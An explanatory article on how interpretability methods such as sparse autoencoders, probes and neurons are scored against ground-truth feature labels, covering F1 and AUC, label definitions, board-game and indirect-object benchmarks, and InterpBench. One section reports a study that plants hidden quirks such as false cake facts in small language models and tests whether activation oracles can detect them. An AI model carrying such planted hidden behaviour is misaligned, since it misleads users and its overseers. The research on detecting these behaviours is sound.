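# Ground-truth feature labels for testing interpretability methods: label definition, annotator noise and synthetic feature catalogues

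## Features, detectors and the scores used to judge them

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal computations. Much of their work on language models concerns features. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that researchers think a model represents internally. Benchmarks compare methods for finding features by checking each method's output against labels. A label is a yes-or-no mark that records whether a feature is present in a text or at a single token (a word or piece of a word that a language model reads as one unit). The labels that a benchmark treats as correct are its ground truth.

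### Activations, features and superposition

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds to a token's list the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward step, which works on that token's list alone (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*). The resulting numbers are the model's activations. Given the token "dog", a model may encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" in its activations, although none of those words appears in the text.

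A list of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a feature can then be a direction in that space. This is how *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) treats features, and most later work follows it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as a sum,

h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + f_d w_d,

where h is the activation, each w is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's value on the current input, usually zero. The formula is a hypothesis about real models, and it does not hold for every feature. Representations of days and months, for instance, can form circles in a plane, which no single direction captures.

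A space can have only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. If a model represents more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition. A reading taken along one direction then also picks up part of the others, but the resulting error stays small as long as features are rare. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, two features stored in a single number as h = f₁ − f₂, where each f is 0 or 1. A positive h means the first feature is present and a negative h means the second is. The reading fails only when both are present, because they cancel to zero. If each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both are present on one input in ten thousand, and the reading accounts for about 99% of each feature's variance.

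That reading is nonlinear because it treats positive and negative values separately. The best linear reading of the same number accounts for only half of the variance, however rare the features are. A linear tool can therefore make a feature look weak even when it is fully usable inside a model.

### Neurons, probes and sparse autoencoders

A detector is anything that gives a score for a feature's presence. The simplest is a neuron, one unit of the network, whose activation is a single number. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues found individual neurons that detect French text. Shi and colleagues recount that deleting one such neuron raised the prediction error (the loss) by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion. The larger model evidently relied very little on its neuron, even though the neuron detected French.

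Many neurons are harder to interpret because they respond to several unrelated features. Superposition is the usual explanation, but features with orthogonal directions also produce such neurons if those directions do not line up with the neuron axes.

A probe avoids the problem by combining many neurons. To build one for French, a researcher collects texts labelled as French or not French, records the model's activations on them, and fits a simple classifier, typically a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the label. Because a probe needs labels from the start, it can find only a feature that someone has already named.

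A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites the model's activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. An encoder computes one number for each direction, a decoder multiplies the directions by those numbers and adds them up, and training rewards the SAE for matching the original activation while keeping most of the numbers at zero. A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its own direction and its own firing. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs for language models typically have between 16,384 and 262,144 latents. It gives the examples of a latent that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", which appears to track mathematics, and another that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", which appears to track misspellings.

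The word "latent" is deliberate, because researchers still want to find out whether a latent matches a feature of the model, and calling it a feature would assume that it does.

Probes have tended to detect features better than SAEs when researchers know what to look for. In a 2024 study of a model trained on chess games, Karvonen and colleagues measured how well each method identified known properties of the board. Linear probes scored 0.98 and the best SAEs 0.48. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also found that probes did much better than five types of SAE on a synthetic feature catalogue, a set of features that the experimenters build themselves so that they know every label exactly.

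### What a method outputs, and why it needs labels

An interpretability method can output a detector, a description (a short text about what a neuron or latent responds to), or both. A probe takes its name from the labels it was trained on. An SAE yields thousands of unnamed detectors, which have to be described in a second step. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the most direct way to do this, which is to gather the texts on which a latent fires most strongly and summarise what they share. A language model usually writes the summary.

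Reading those texts is a poor check on the result. One latent in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) fires only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Anyone who looked only at its firings might well conclude that "apostrophes" describes it exactly. To find the exceptions, someone has to mark every apostrophe in a body of text and compare those marks with the latent's firings. A line of code can mark apostrophes, but deciding whether a text is in French takes more judgement, and deciding whether it is sarcastic takes much more.

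Some measures of SAE quality need no labels. The main one is how closely the SAE's reconstruction of an activation matches the original. These measures assess the activation as a whole, not whether a particular latent corresponds to a property that a person could name. Shu and colleagues therefore list the absence of ground-truth labels as the basic difficulty in evaluating SAEs.

Where labels exist, the same scoring procedure works for every kind of detector. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) treat neurons, probes and latents as units that return one number per input, and fit 19 earlier evaluation methods into that framework. Each method uses two columns of data, the unit's activations and the labels.

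### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a benchmark contains 10,000 tokens, of which 100 are French. A feature's prevalence, written π, is the share of tokens in which it is truly present, so the prevalence of French here is 1%. A detector for French fires on 160 tokens, of which 90 are French.

| | Detector fires | Detector silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 90 true positives | 10 false negatives | 100 |
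| Not French | 70 false positives | 9,830 true negatives | 9,900 |
| Total | 160 | 9,840 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of detections that are correct, here 90 out of 160, or 0.56. Recall is the share of positives that are found, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. This detector finds nearly all the French but also fires on much that isn't French, whereas the apostrophe latent has perfect precision but incomplete recall.

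F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP, FP and FN are the counts of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The example gives 180/260, or 0.69. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, which blocks an easy way to cheat. A detector that fires on every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.01. The ordinary average of those is a respectable-looking 0.51, while F1 is 0.02.

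F1 also depends on prevalence, which matters when comparing scores across features. The French detector finds 90% of French tokens and fires wrongly on 0.7% of the others. If those rates stay the same and only the text changes, F1 rises to 0.92 when 10% of the tokens are French. It drops to 0.20 when 0.1% are, because false positives then far outnumber true positives.

### Thresholds and AUC

Neurons, probes and latents return graded scores, but the table records only whether the detector fired. Someone therefore has to pick a threshold, the score above which the detector counts as firing. Raising the threshold removes detections, generally the doubtful ones first, so recall falls and precision usually rises. If a higher threshold left the French detector with 95 detections, 75 of them right, precision would be 0.79, recall 0.75 and F1 0.77. The detector would look noticeably better even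 though the model, the text and the labels were unchanged.

The threshold for counting a latent as firing varies. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count any activation above zero. The description test in SAEBench, a widely used benchmark suite for SAEs, uses a threshold of 1% of the highest activation found for the latent, according to *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025). Oikarinen and colleagues found that measures using the graded scores did somewhat better than measures that first convert them to yes or no, probably because no single cut-off rule suits every neuron.

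AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 means that every positive outscores every negative, and random scores would give 0.5. An AUC near 0 means that the scores reliably separate positives from negatives, but rank the negatives higher. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives examples of both extremes in a test for Arabic. A neuron described as "activation on Arabic grammatical forms and prefixes" has an AUC of 1.000, and one described as responding to miscellaneous Arabic words and phrases has an AUC of 0.094.

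The weakness of AUC is that it ignores how heavily the negatives outnumber the positives. Suppose a detector gives its 99 highest scores among the 10,000 tokens to tokens that are not French, its next 100 to all the French ones, and lower scores to the rest. Each French token then outscores 9,801 of the 9,900 others, so the AUC is 0.99. But any threshold low enough to catch a French token also makes the detector fire on those 99 wrong ones, and the best possible F1 is 0.67.

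### Why accuracy says little about rare features

Accuracy is the share of all tokens that the detector classifies correctly. The French detector with an F1 of 0.69 has an accuracy of 0.992, while a detector that never fires has an accuracy of 0.990. Nearly all of the French detector's accuracy comes from its 9,830 true negatives, which F1 leaves out.

Published results show the same compression. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's probes averaged 0.9998 on accuracy and 0.9999 on AUC, so these two scores can barely distinguish one probe from another. The probes' mean F1 was lower, at 0.974, and the best SAEs in the same tests peaked at an F1 of about 0.88.

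Oikarinen and colleagues tested the measures themselves. For each neuron, they took the labels for the best-fitting concept and corrupted them, either by deleting half of the positive labels at random or by adding random ones until there were twice as many. A usable measure should give a lower score after either change. F1 fell noticeably for 94% of neurons when labels were missing and for almost all of them when there were extra labels. Accuracy fell noticeably for only 24% and 70%, respectively. AUC fell noticeably for 95% of neurons when labels were missing, but for only 59% when there were extra labels.

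This happened because the features were rare. Suppose a perfect detector fires on the 10 tokens in 10,000 that contain a feature. If 10 other tokens are wrongly marked as positive, the detector's measured accuracy falls only from 1 to 0.999, but its F1 falls from 1 to 0.67. Only five of the 18 measures in the study passed both tests, including F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds. SAE training pushes latents to fire rarely, so F1 is more informative than accuracy for judging them.

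### What a low F1 leaves open

A measure that is sensitive to bad labels will also give a detector a lower score because of them. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets. Out of six test pictures, it fires on the two dogs and the cat but not on the bear, the monkey or the flamingo. Its scores depend on the benchmark's label definition, which is the rule for what counts as the feature being present.

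| Label definition | Pictures marked positive | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Pet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Oikarinen and colleagues swap the terms precision and recall because they ask how well the description predicts the neuron, but F1 is the same either way. The neuron is the same in every row. A benchmark with labels only for "animal" would give an F1 of 0.67, and a reader could easily mistake the neuron for a mediocre animal detector.

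Real benchmarks don't come with known correct labels, so a low F1 could be due to the method, the label definition or the annotator, meaning the person or language model assigning the labels. The 70 tokens that lowered the French detector's precision may be the detector's mistakes. But some could be French surnames in English sentences, which a looser definition would have counted, and others could be French words that the annotator overlooked. The method may also have more than one part that can fail. Kim and colleagues point out that a low score for a latent's description mixes the failures of the SAE with those of the language model that wrote the description, and that no ground truth is available to separate them.

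## What "ground truth" can mean for a feature inside a model

Even if nobody disputes a benchmark's label definition and its annotator makes no mistakes, the labels describe the texts, whereas the method under test is meant to describe the model that reads them. Whether correct labels can establish if that description is right depends on where the labels come from. Researchers use "ground truth" for at least four things: a property of the text, a variable the task requires, a variable that drives the model's output, and a mechanism the experimenter put into the model.

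### Four kinds of ground truth

The sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" should end with "Mary". Its first name is Mary, and its second and third are both John. With correct labels for these properties of the text, a researcher can establish whether a detector's firing tracks them on a set of sentences, but not whether the model uses the same properties. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) tried to approximate the workings of GPT-2 Small using two descriptions of such sentences that contain the same information. The approximation was poor when they used the first, second and third names, and good when they used the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

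A task can also require a variable. Completing such sentences reliably requires working out which name occurs twice, so a model that does well must have that information in some form, but its performance doesn't reveal which form. In the board game Othello, where players turn over each other's discs, predicting legal moves requires knowing who holds each square. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, found that interpretable latents in game-playing models typically track whether a piece belongs to the player about to move, whereas a benchmark might naturally label the discs as black or white. Suppose a latent perfectly detects the mover's discs on one square, and each colour holds that square equally often, whoever's turn it is. Against the label "white disc here", the latent has a precision and recall of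 0.5, and therefore an F1 of 0.5, despite detecting the mover's discs without error.

Researchers can test a model more directly with an intervention, which means changing an activation while the model runs and recording the effect on the output. If replacing the internal record of "Mary" with that of "Mike" makes the model answer "Mike", the output evidently depends on that record. But an intervention can also change the output by breaking something. In *SAGE*, Venhoff, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 Small's record of the repeated name, and its predictions changed to general words such as "the". A researcher who checked only whether the output changed would have counted this edit as a success. Venhoff and colleagues think it weakened the signal that suppresses the repeated name instead of replacing it with one for another name.

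Finally, an experimenter can build a network that computes chosen variables. If a method fails to find the mechanism, the method is at fault, because the experimenter knows the mechanism is there. Success is harder to interpret. For example, networks compiled directly from a program have no superposition, so a method that can't handle superposition could still score perfectly on them. Synthetic feature catalogues often generate activations directly instead of taking them from a trained model.

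### From a label to a unit

A benchmark that scores single latents by their F1 against text labels relies on an argument like this:

1. The text has property P.
2. The model represents P.
3. The model represents P as one unit.
4. Therefore, a good method has a unit that fires exactly on P.

Whether the text has P is usually the easiest part to check, though borderline cases and annotator errors can make it uncertain. A short program can compute the labels exactly for board games and sentences built from a template.

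"The model represents P" may mean that the activations contain information about P or that the model uses that information. A probe tests only whether the information is present. A model may hardly use what a detector finds, as with the French neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Even a test for presence needs a baseline, because an untrained network also passes along some information about its input.

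"One unit" is also ambiguous, since it could mean one direction in the model's activations or one latent in an SAE. Even if the model uses a single direction for P, the conclusion needs a further assumption about the method, because SAE training doesn't directly reward giving each of the model's directions its own latent.

### Board-state labels in chess and Othello models

In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues used error-free labels to examine assumptions about two game-playing models. The Othello model, from *Emergent World Representations* (2022), was trained on lists of moves without being given the rules or the structure of the board. The chess model had the same design, was trained on 16 million human games, and predicted a legal move 99.8% of the time. The researchers trained more than 500 SAEs for each game.

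Each label records whether a particular kind of piece stands on a particular square. Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 labels, and Othello has 128. Karvonen and colleagues took activations only from the token just before white's move, so that "white" and "mine" would refer to the same pieces.

They used two scores. Coverage takes the best F1 that any single latent achieves for each label, at its best threshold, and averages these over all the labels:

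coverage = (1/|G|) Σ_g max_t max_i F1(latent i at threshold t, label g),

where G is the set of labels. Board reconstruction drops the requirement that one latent match one label. For each label, it collects every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 on 1,000 games, and predicts that the piece is present whenever any of them fires. It then computes the F1 of the predicted boards on another 1,000 games.

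| Game and score | Best SAE, model with random weights | Best SAE, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The probes recovered nearly the whole board, so the trained models' activations contain it. SAEs trained on a network with random weights did far worse, which suggests that the higher scores depend on something the model learned. Still, these SAEs scored 0.27 for Othello, so a score above zero doesn't establish that a model has learned a property.

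Single latents matched the chess labels poorly on average, but groups of precise latents recovered most of the board. This gap between coverage and reconstruction bears on the assumption that each feature corresponds to a single unit. For instance, a latent that detects a common arrangement of several pieces is precise for each piece in it but misses that piece in other arrangements. Such a latent scores poorly on coverage but still helps reconstruct the board.

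Other latents fit none of the square-by-square labels. One detected a rook threatening a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Karvonen and colleagues added labels for strategic situations like this, but they had to choose the labels from their own knowledge of chess, and they acknowledge that their scores depend on such preconceptions.

It is also unclear how far the results carry over to ordinary text. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that an Othello model uses far more features at once than language models, because describing a board takes many features. These games may therefore be an unusually hard test for methods that assume sparse features.

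### Supervised dictionaries for the indirect-object task

Makelov and colleagues wanted reference features that matched a language model's own computation. They chose indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John, because Wang and colleagues had traced in 2022 how GPT-2 Small does it. Some attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step) detect the repeated name and its position. Others pass on a signal to ignore that name, and a third group copies the remaining name to the output.

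This account suggested three attributes for each sentence: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, the repeated name), and the order in which the two names first appear. Makelov and colleagues filled three sentence templates with names from a list of 216, and set aside one template and half of the names for testing. GPT-2 Small completed about 91% of the test sentences correctly.

From the attributes they built a supervised dictionary, with one vector for every value of every attribute. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where this is true, minus the average over all sentences:

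u(object = Mary) = E[a | object = Mary] − E[a].

The overall average plus the three vectors that apply to a sentence should then approximate its activation:

a ≈ E[a] + u(object) + u(subject) + u(order).

This construction includes a check on whether the model represents an attribute. If no linear probe can predict the attribute from the activations better than always guessing its most common value, the attribute's vectors shrink to zero as the amount of data grows. Makelov and colleagues computed the vectors from 20,000 sentences for the 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' account, then ran the same three tests on the resulting dictionary and on SAEs.

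The test of approximation uses the logit difference, which is the model's logit for the correct name minus its logit for the repeated one. Makelov and colleagues replaced the activations of a group of heads with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference remained. They also did the reverse, keeping only the average activation and the part that the reconstruction had missed. If the dictionary captures everything relevant, this should impair the model as much as substituting the average alone. The supervised dictionary did well on both tests, as did SAEs trained on the task's own sentences, but SAEs trained on general web text did not.

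For the test of control, they edited one attribute and left the others alone. To change Mary to Mike, they computed

a − u(object = Mary) + u(object = Mike).

An edit counted as accurate if the model then predicted the same next token as it did with an activation taken from a real sentence about Mike. SAE edits were limited to an equally small change, removing one latent and adding another. The latents were chosen either by how close the edited activation came to the one from the real sentence, or by their F1 for the names in question.

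An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of two names and an order. Swapping a single latent would then overwrite the whole activation, and the edit would appear to work even though the SAE had not separated the attributes. To rule this out, Makelov and colleagues measured how much of the original reconstruction each edit removed. The basic type of SAE did markedly worse than the supervised dictionary. Newer types came close to it, especially top-k SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of latents to be active at once. They came closest when the choice of latents didn't depend on F1.

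The test of interpretability compared the sentences on which each latent fired with sets of sentences that a person could describe, such as those where the indirect object is Mary, and with combinations of such sets. Many latents reached an F1 above 0.8, which guarantees that precision and recall are both at least 0.67. The supervised vectors have an F1 of 1 by definition, so Makelov and colleagues gave them a harder test. They broke down the heads' attention scores into contributions from pairs of vectors. Most contributions were close to zero, and the large ones mostly matched Wang and colleagues' account. Unexpectedly, one head suppressed the indirect object as well as the repeated name.

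### When one attribute becomes many latents

The same experiments provide evidence against assuming that if a model represents P, a good method will have a unit for P. In one head, SAEs repeatedly split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents. Each latent fired on a small set of sentences with no clear meaning of its own, and the sets hardly overlapped. If ten latents divided one value equally between them and never fired wrongly, each would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, giving an F1 of 0.18.

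Chance in training doesn't fully explain the splitting, because similar latents appeared in SAEs trained with other random starting points and other data. Makelov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial activations drawn from two clusters. They found that a larger SAE with suitable random starting values could achieve a lower training loss than an SAE with two latents, even with unlimited data. SAE training can therefore favour many latents over one per cluster, even when the clusters are built into the data.

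In the same head, by contrast, the low score for subject names reflected a real failure of the SAEs, because the model represented those names and used them. The activations contained both the subject and indirect-object names, and deleting either changed the logit difference by about 0.5. At the best settings, SAEs had a latent with an F1 of at least 0.5 for 85% of the indirect-object names, but for only 10% of the subject names. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when Makelov and colleagues shrank them, more latents for subject names appeared.

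The main limitation of supervised dictionaries is that someone has to supply the attributes. Makelov and colleagues chose attributes that fit the known computation, but other sets might fit too. One alternative, with separate vectors for each name in each position, produced nearly the same reconstructions. The approach had mixed results on two further tasks. In one, the model had to end a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1711 to the year 17" with a later year. Swapping two latents produced the intended prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without intervention. In the other, a small model trained on children's stories had to recall a child's favourite animals and sport, and changing up to eight latents did not match the effect of the supervised vectors.

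### SAGE: finding the places automatically

Few tasks come with an account as detailed as Wang and colleagues'. Venhoff and colleagues therefore replaced it with an automatic search. For each attribute, they took 250 pairs of sentences that differ only in that attribute. They then estimated how the logit difference would change if the activation from one sentence replaced the other's on a single connection between heads. Trying every connection separately would be slow, so they approximated the effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes:

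change ≈ (a₂ − a₁) · ½(g₁ + g₂),

where a₁ and a₂ are the activations on the two sentences and g₁ and g₂ are the gradients. They kept the connections with the largest average effects and built supervised dictionaries there from 10,000 sentences. They also found a way to apply SAEs trained on a model's main stream of activations to the output of individual heads, which avoids training a new SAE for every head.

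On the indirect-object task, the resulting dictionary scored above 0.95 in both directions of the approximation test, and over 90% of its edits succeeded. The SAEs did worse. For the subject and the order of the names, even 16 changes to their latents had little effect on the model's predictions.

Venhoff and colleagues then tested GPT-2 Small, Pythia 70M and Gemma-2-2B on a task in which the model continues a pattern from earlier in its input. The supervised dictionaries scored above 0.9 on approximation and succeeded in over 80% of edits. In Gemma, for one group of connections, 16 changes to the latents raised the success rate from zero to between 40% and 50%. With two changes, an SAE with about 65,000 latents succeeded in 25% of cases, and one with about 16,000 succeeded in around 5%.

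These results make supervised dictionaries a useful reference for larger models, but they don't prove that the attributes are the model's own variables. SAGE selects places where an attribute affects the output, so the success of edits there is partly expected. The method also needs sentences in which a researcher can change one attribute without changing anything else. That is easy for a name in a template but much harder for something like sarcasm.

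### Compiled transformers and InterpBench

Even a well-tested account of a natural model may be wrong or incomplete. With a compiled transformer, the experimenter knows the network's circuit, meaning the components that do the computation and the connections between them. Tracr, for example, takes a program written in RASP, a small language for operations that transformers can perform, and produces the weights of a transformer that carries it out. But Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench* that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, and none of the features are in superposition.

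InterpBench instead trains networks that carry out the same programs but are more like ordinary ones. It contains 86 networks, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. Training starts by pairing each component of the compiled network with a component of the new one. Both networks then process the same input, with the activations of one matched pair of components replaced by those from a second input. Training penalises any difference between the two outputs.

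This procedure alone is not enough, because it never intervenes on components that have no partner. Gupta and colleagues give the example of the function 3x + 2 and a network of three components, only one of which belongs to the circuit. That component can pass every swapping test while the others still affect the output. Their stricter version also swaps the activations of components without partners, and penalises the network if its answer changes. They trained the main models until the models passed both kinds of test on all the validation data. Interventions outside the circuit then had little effect, whereas they often had a large effect in networks trained without the extra penalty.

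In a later check, Gupta and colleagues found that only components in the circuit mattered when they replaced activations with their averages, but components outside it also mattered when they set activations to zero. They note that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider setting activations to zero unreliable.

Researchers force an algorithm on a network because they can't be sure which one it would learn through ordinary training. A more general objection to this approach is that the resulting network may not resemble an ordinarily trained one. Gupta and colleagues offer some evidence that their networks do. In one example they plot, the distribution of weights is much closer to that of an ordinarily trained network than to that of a compiled one. Their networks also behave more like ordinary ones when researchers disable the components that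 a circuit-finding method has rejected.

One of the benchmark's results nevertheless suggests that the training matters. ACDC, an intervention-based circuit-finding method, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing (p ≈ 0.0004), which relies on gradients, although earlier comparisons had found little difference between them. Gupta and colleagues noticed very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. Some of ACDC's lead may therefore come from the way they planted the circuits, although another gradient-based method did about as well as ACDC.

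This also weakens Gupta and colleagues' case for treating InterpBench as a worst-case test, on which a method that fails will also fail on large models. That holds only if the planted networks are easier in every respect that matters, and very small gradients may make them harder for some methods. InterpBench also provides no evidence about SAEs, which Gupta and colleagues left out because each network performs a single task and has too few features for a meaningful test.

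### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

Researchers also train known behaviours into full language models. They use these models, called model organisms, to test whether an interpretability method can uncover the behaviour. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (July 2026) reported in *The Model Organism Lottery* that the outcome depends heavily on how researchers trained the behaviour into the model.

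They planted three harmless quirks: belief in eight false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training methods for each quirk. Two fine-tuned a finished model on example conversations, with or without unrelated data mixed in, and two did the same with documents that embed the quirk. Another two used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The seventh, and the most realistic, added the quirk to the data for the DPO stage of the model's original training. They made 61 models this way from two base models, OLMo2-1B and Gemma 3 1B, then trained 96 more by distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher's answers.

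Because a model that shows its quirk more often might be easier to detect, Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training to even out the rates. On test prompts, nearly all the models with a given quirk showed it at a rate within 6 percentage points of the most realistic version's. They also checked that the quirk rarely appeared elsewhere, and excluded a group of submarine models whose ordinary outputs revealed too much.

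They tried four methods for uncovering the quirk. One used activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles' average accuracy varied widely.

| How the model acquired the quirk | Mean accuracy of activation oracles |
|---|---|
| Direct training, all methods | 41.1% |
| Distillation, all trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Distillation, teacher trained on conversations | 28.9% |
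| Distillation, teacher trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distillation, teacher trained with DPO | 5.6% |

The oracles also did poorly on models given the most realistic form of direct training, averaging 10.8% accuracy. Mixing in unrelated data had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons with OLMo models, it lowered the oracles' accuracy substantially in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also varied by quirk and sometimes by base model. These differences seem unlikely to be due to chance, since retraining the cake models with the data in a different order changed the scores very little. However, the researchers retrained only the cake models, whose quirk was generally hard to detect.

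SAEs gave so little valid signal that Szablewski and colleagues left them out of the main results, so those results don't directly measure how well latents match features. The models are also small, and two models that show a quirk at the same rate may still differ in other ways. Still, the experiment exposes a problem for any benchmark built on planted behaviour. The label "this model favours Italian food" was true of every model in its family, but a method's chance of discovering the preference depended on which model the researchers tested. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on several versions of a behaviour, including distilled ones, and reporting how often each version shows it.

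## Where a label begins and ends: the problem of definition

A chess square either holds a white rook or it doesn't, so people have almost no reason to disagree about labels for board games. Ordinary text leaves more room for disagreement. Suppose a researcher asks two people to mark every word about dogs in the sentence "Rex was dog-tired, so Anna gave him half of her hot dog." One marks "dog" both times. The other marks "Rex" and "him", because those words refer to a dog. They marked none of the same words, but neither made a mistake, because the instruction didn't specify whether "about dogs" meant the word or the animal.

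An annotator who overlooks the word "dog" after agreeing to mark it has made an error, but annotators can also disagree because the definition is unclear. Agreement statistics count both cases as disagreement, so low agreement may mean that the definition needs more detail, not that the annotators need to take more care.

### One detector, three definitions

Suppose a detector fires on 12 tokens, ten of which are the word "dog" and two of which are breed names. Its F1 score depends on which tokens the benchmark counts as positive.

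| What counts as positive | Positive tokens | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "dog" | 10 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Any word for a dog, including breeds and pronouns | 25 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Every token of a sentence about dogs | 200 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The detector's two firings on breed names are false positives under the narrowest definition and correct detections under the other two.

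The best threshold also depends on the definition. Suppose the breed names get the lowest scores of the 12 tokens, and a researcher raises the threshold just enough to exclude them. F1 rises from 0.91 to 1 if the label is the word "dog", but falls from 0.65 to 0.57 if the label is any word for a dog.

A different label definition can even reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a second detector fires on all 200 tokens of the sentences about dogs and nowhere else. Its F1 is 0.10 when the label is the word "dog" and 1 when the label is sentences about dogs, so it ranks below the original detector under the first definition and above it under the second.

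### What a definition has to settle

A benchmark can attach its labels to tokens, to spans of several tokens, or to whole texts. Suppose the 200 tokens in the example form ten sentences of 20 tokens, each containing "dog" once. If the benchmark labels sentences instead, and counts a sentence as detected when the detector fires anywhere in it, the original detector's F1 rises from 0.11 to 1, even though the meaning of "about dogs" hasn't changed.

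Labelling every token in a sentence also creates positives that no detector could find. These language models process text from left to right, so in "Yesterday afternoon the dog", the activations at the first three words can't contain information about the dog unless earlier text has mentioned it. If "dog" is on average the eighth token of its sentence, 70 of the 200 positive tokens come too early. A detector that found all the others without a single false positive would have an F1 of only 0.79.

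Labels that span several tokens raise a smaller version of this problem. A model's tokenizer may split "Labrador" into two tokens, and the model may recognise the breed only at the second. If both tokens are labelled positive, a detector that recognises every Labrador but fires only on the second token finds half of the positives.

The choice between labelling the word and labelling the thing it refers to also affects figurative uses. Suppose three of the detector's ten "dog" tokens come from "hot dog" and "dog-tired". If the definition requires the literal sense of the word, only seven of the ten count as positives, and F1 falls from 0.91 to 0.74. A definition based on the animal would exclude the same three tokens but add names and pronouns that refer to dogs.

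Whether a feature's firing counts as an error can depend on how broadly the label is defined. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers found that a feature they had taken to mean "God" might fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. A firing on a description of a monastery would be a false positive if the label were "God", but correct if it were "religious text". No sensible broadening of the label would cover the unrelated texts.

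Researchers also have to decide whether weak activations count. Suppose the dog detector responds weakly to 30 more tokens, such as "wolf", "leash" and "barked". F1 for the word "dog" stays at 0.91 if only strong activations count, but drops to 0.38 if any activation above zero counts. The higher figure is easier to defend if the model doesn't use the weak activations, which researchers can find out only by testing it.

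Finally, a definition can combine several concepts. "The word 'dog' or a breed name" may fit the detector perfectly, and most people would accept it as a single idea. But a researcher who can join concepts with "or" can reach an F1 of 1 for any detector by listing everything it fired on in a given text, and that list may fail on the next text. A combined definition therefore needs a test on new text, and ideally some reason why its parts belong together.

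### The dispute over "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

In October 2026, researchers began arguing publicly about when several responses count as one concept. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, claimed that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis.

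His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, that fires for the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Cammarata and his co-authors presented it as a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a bullet train's nose and a pool table's corner also activate it, and round shapes inhibit it. The labels "cat or car" and "V shape" fit the original pictures equally well, but only "V shape" also fits the pool table.

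Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related responses as it develops. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives his example of a neuron that responds to "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself". Because "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", a benchmark with labels for "iy" would count the response to it as a false positive, while one that followed the neuron's development would count it as correct.

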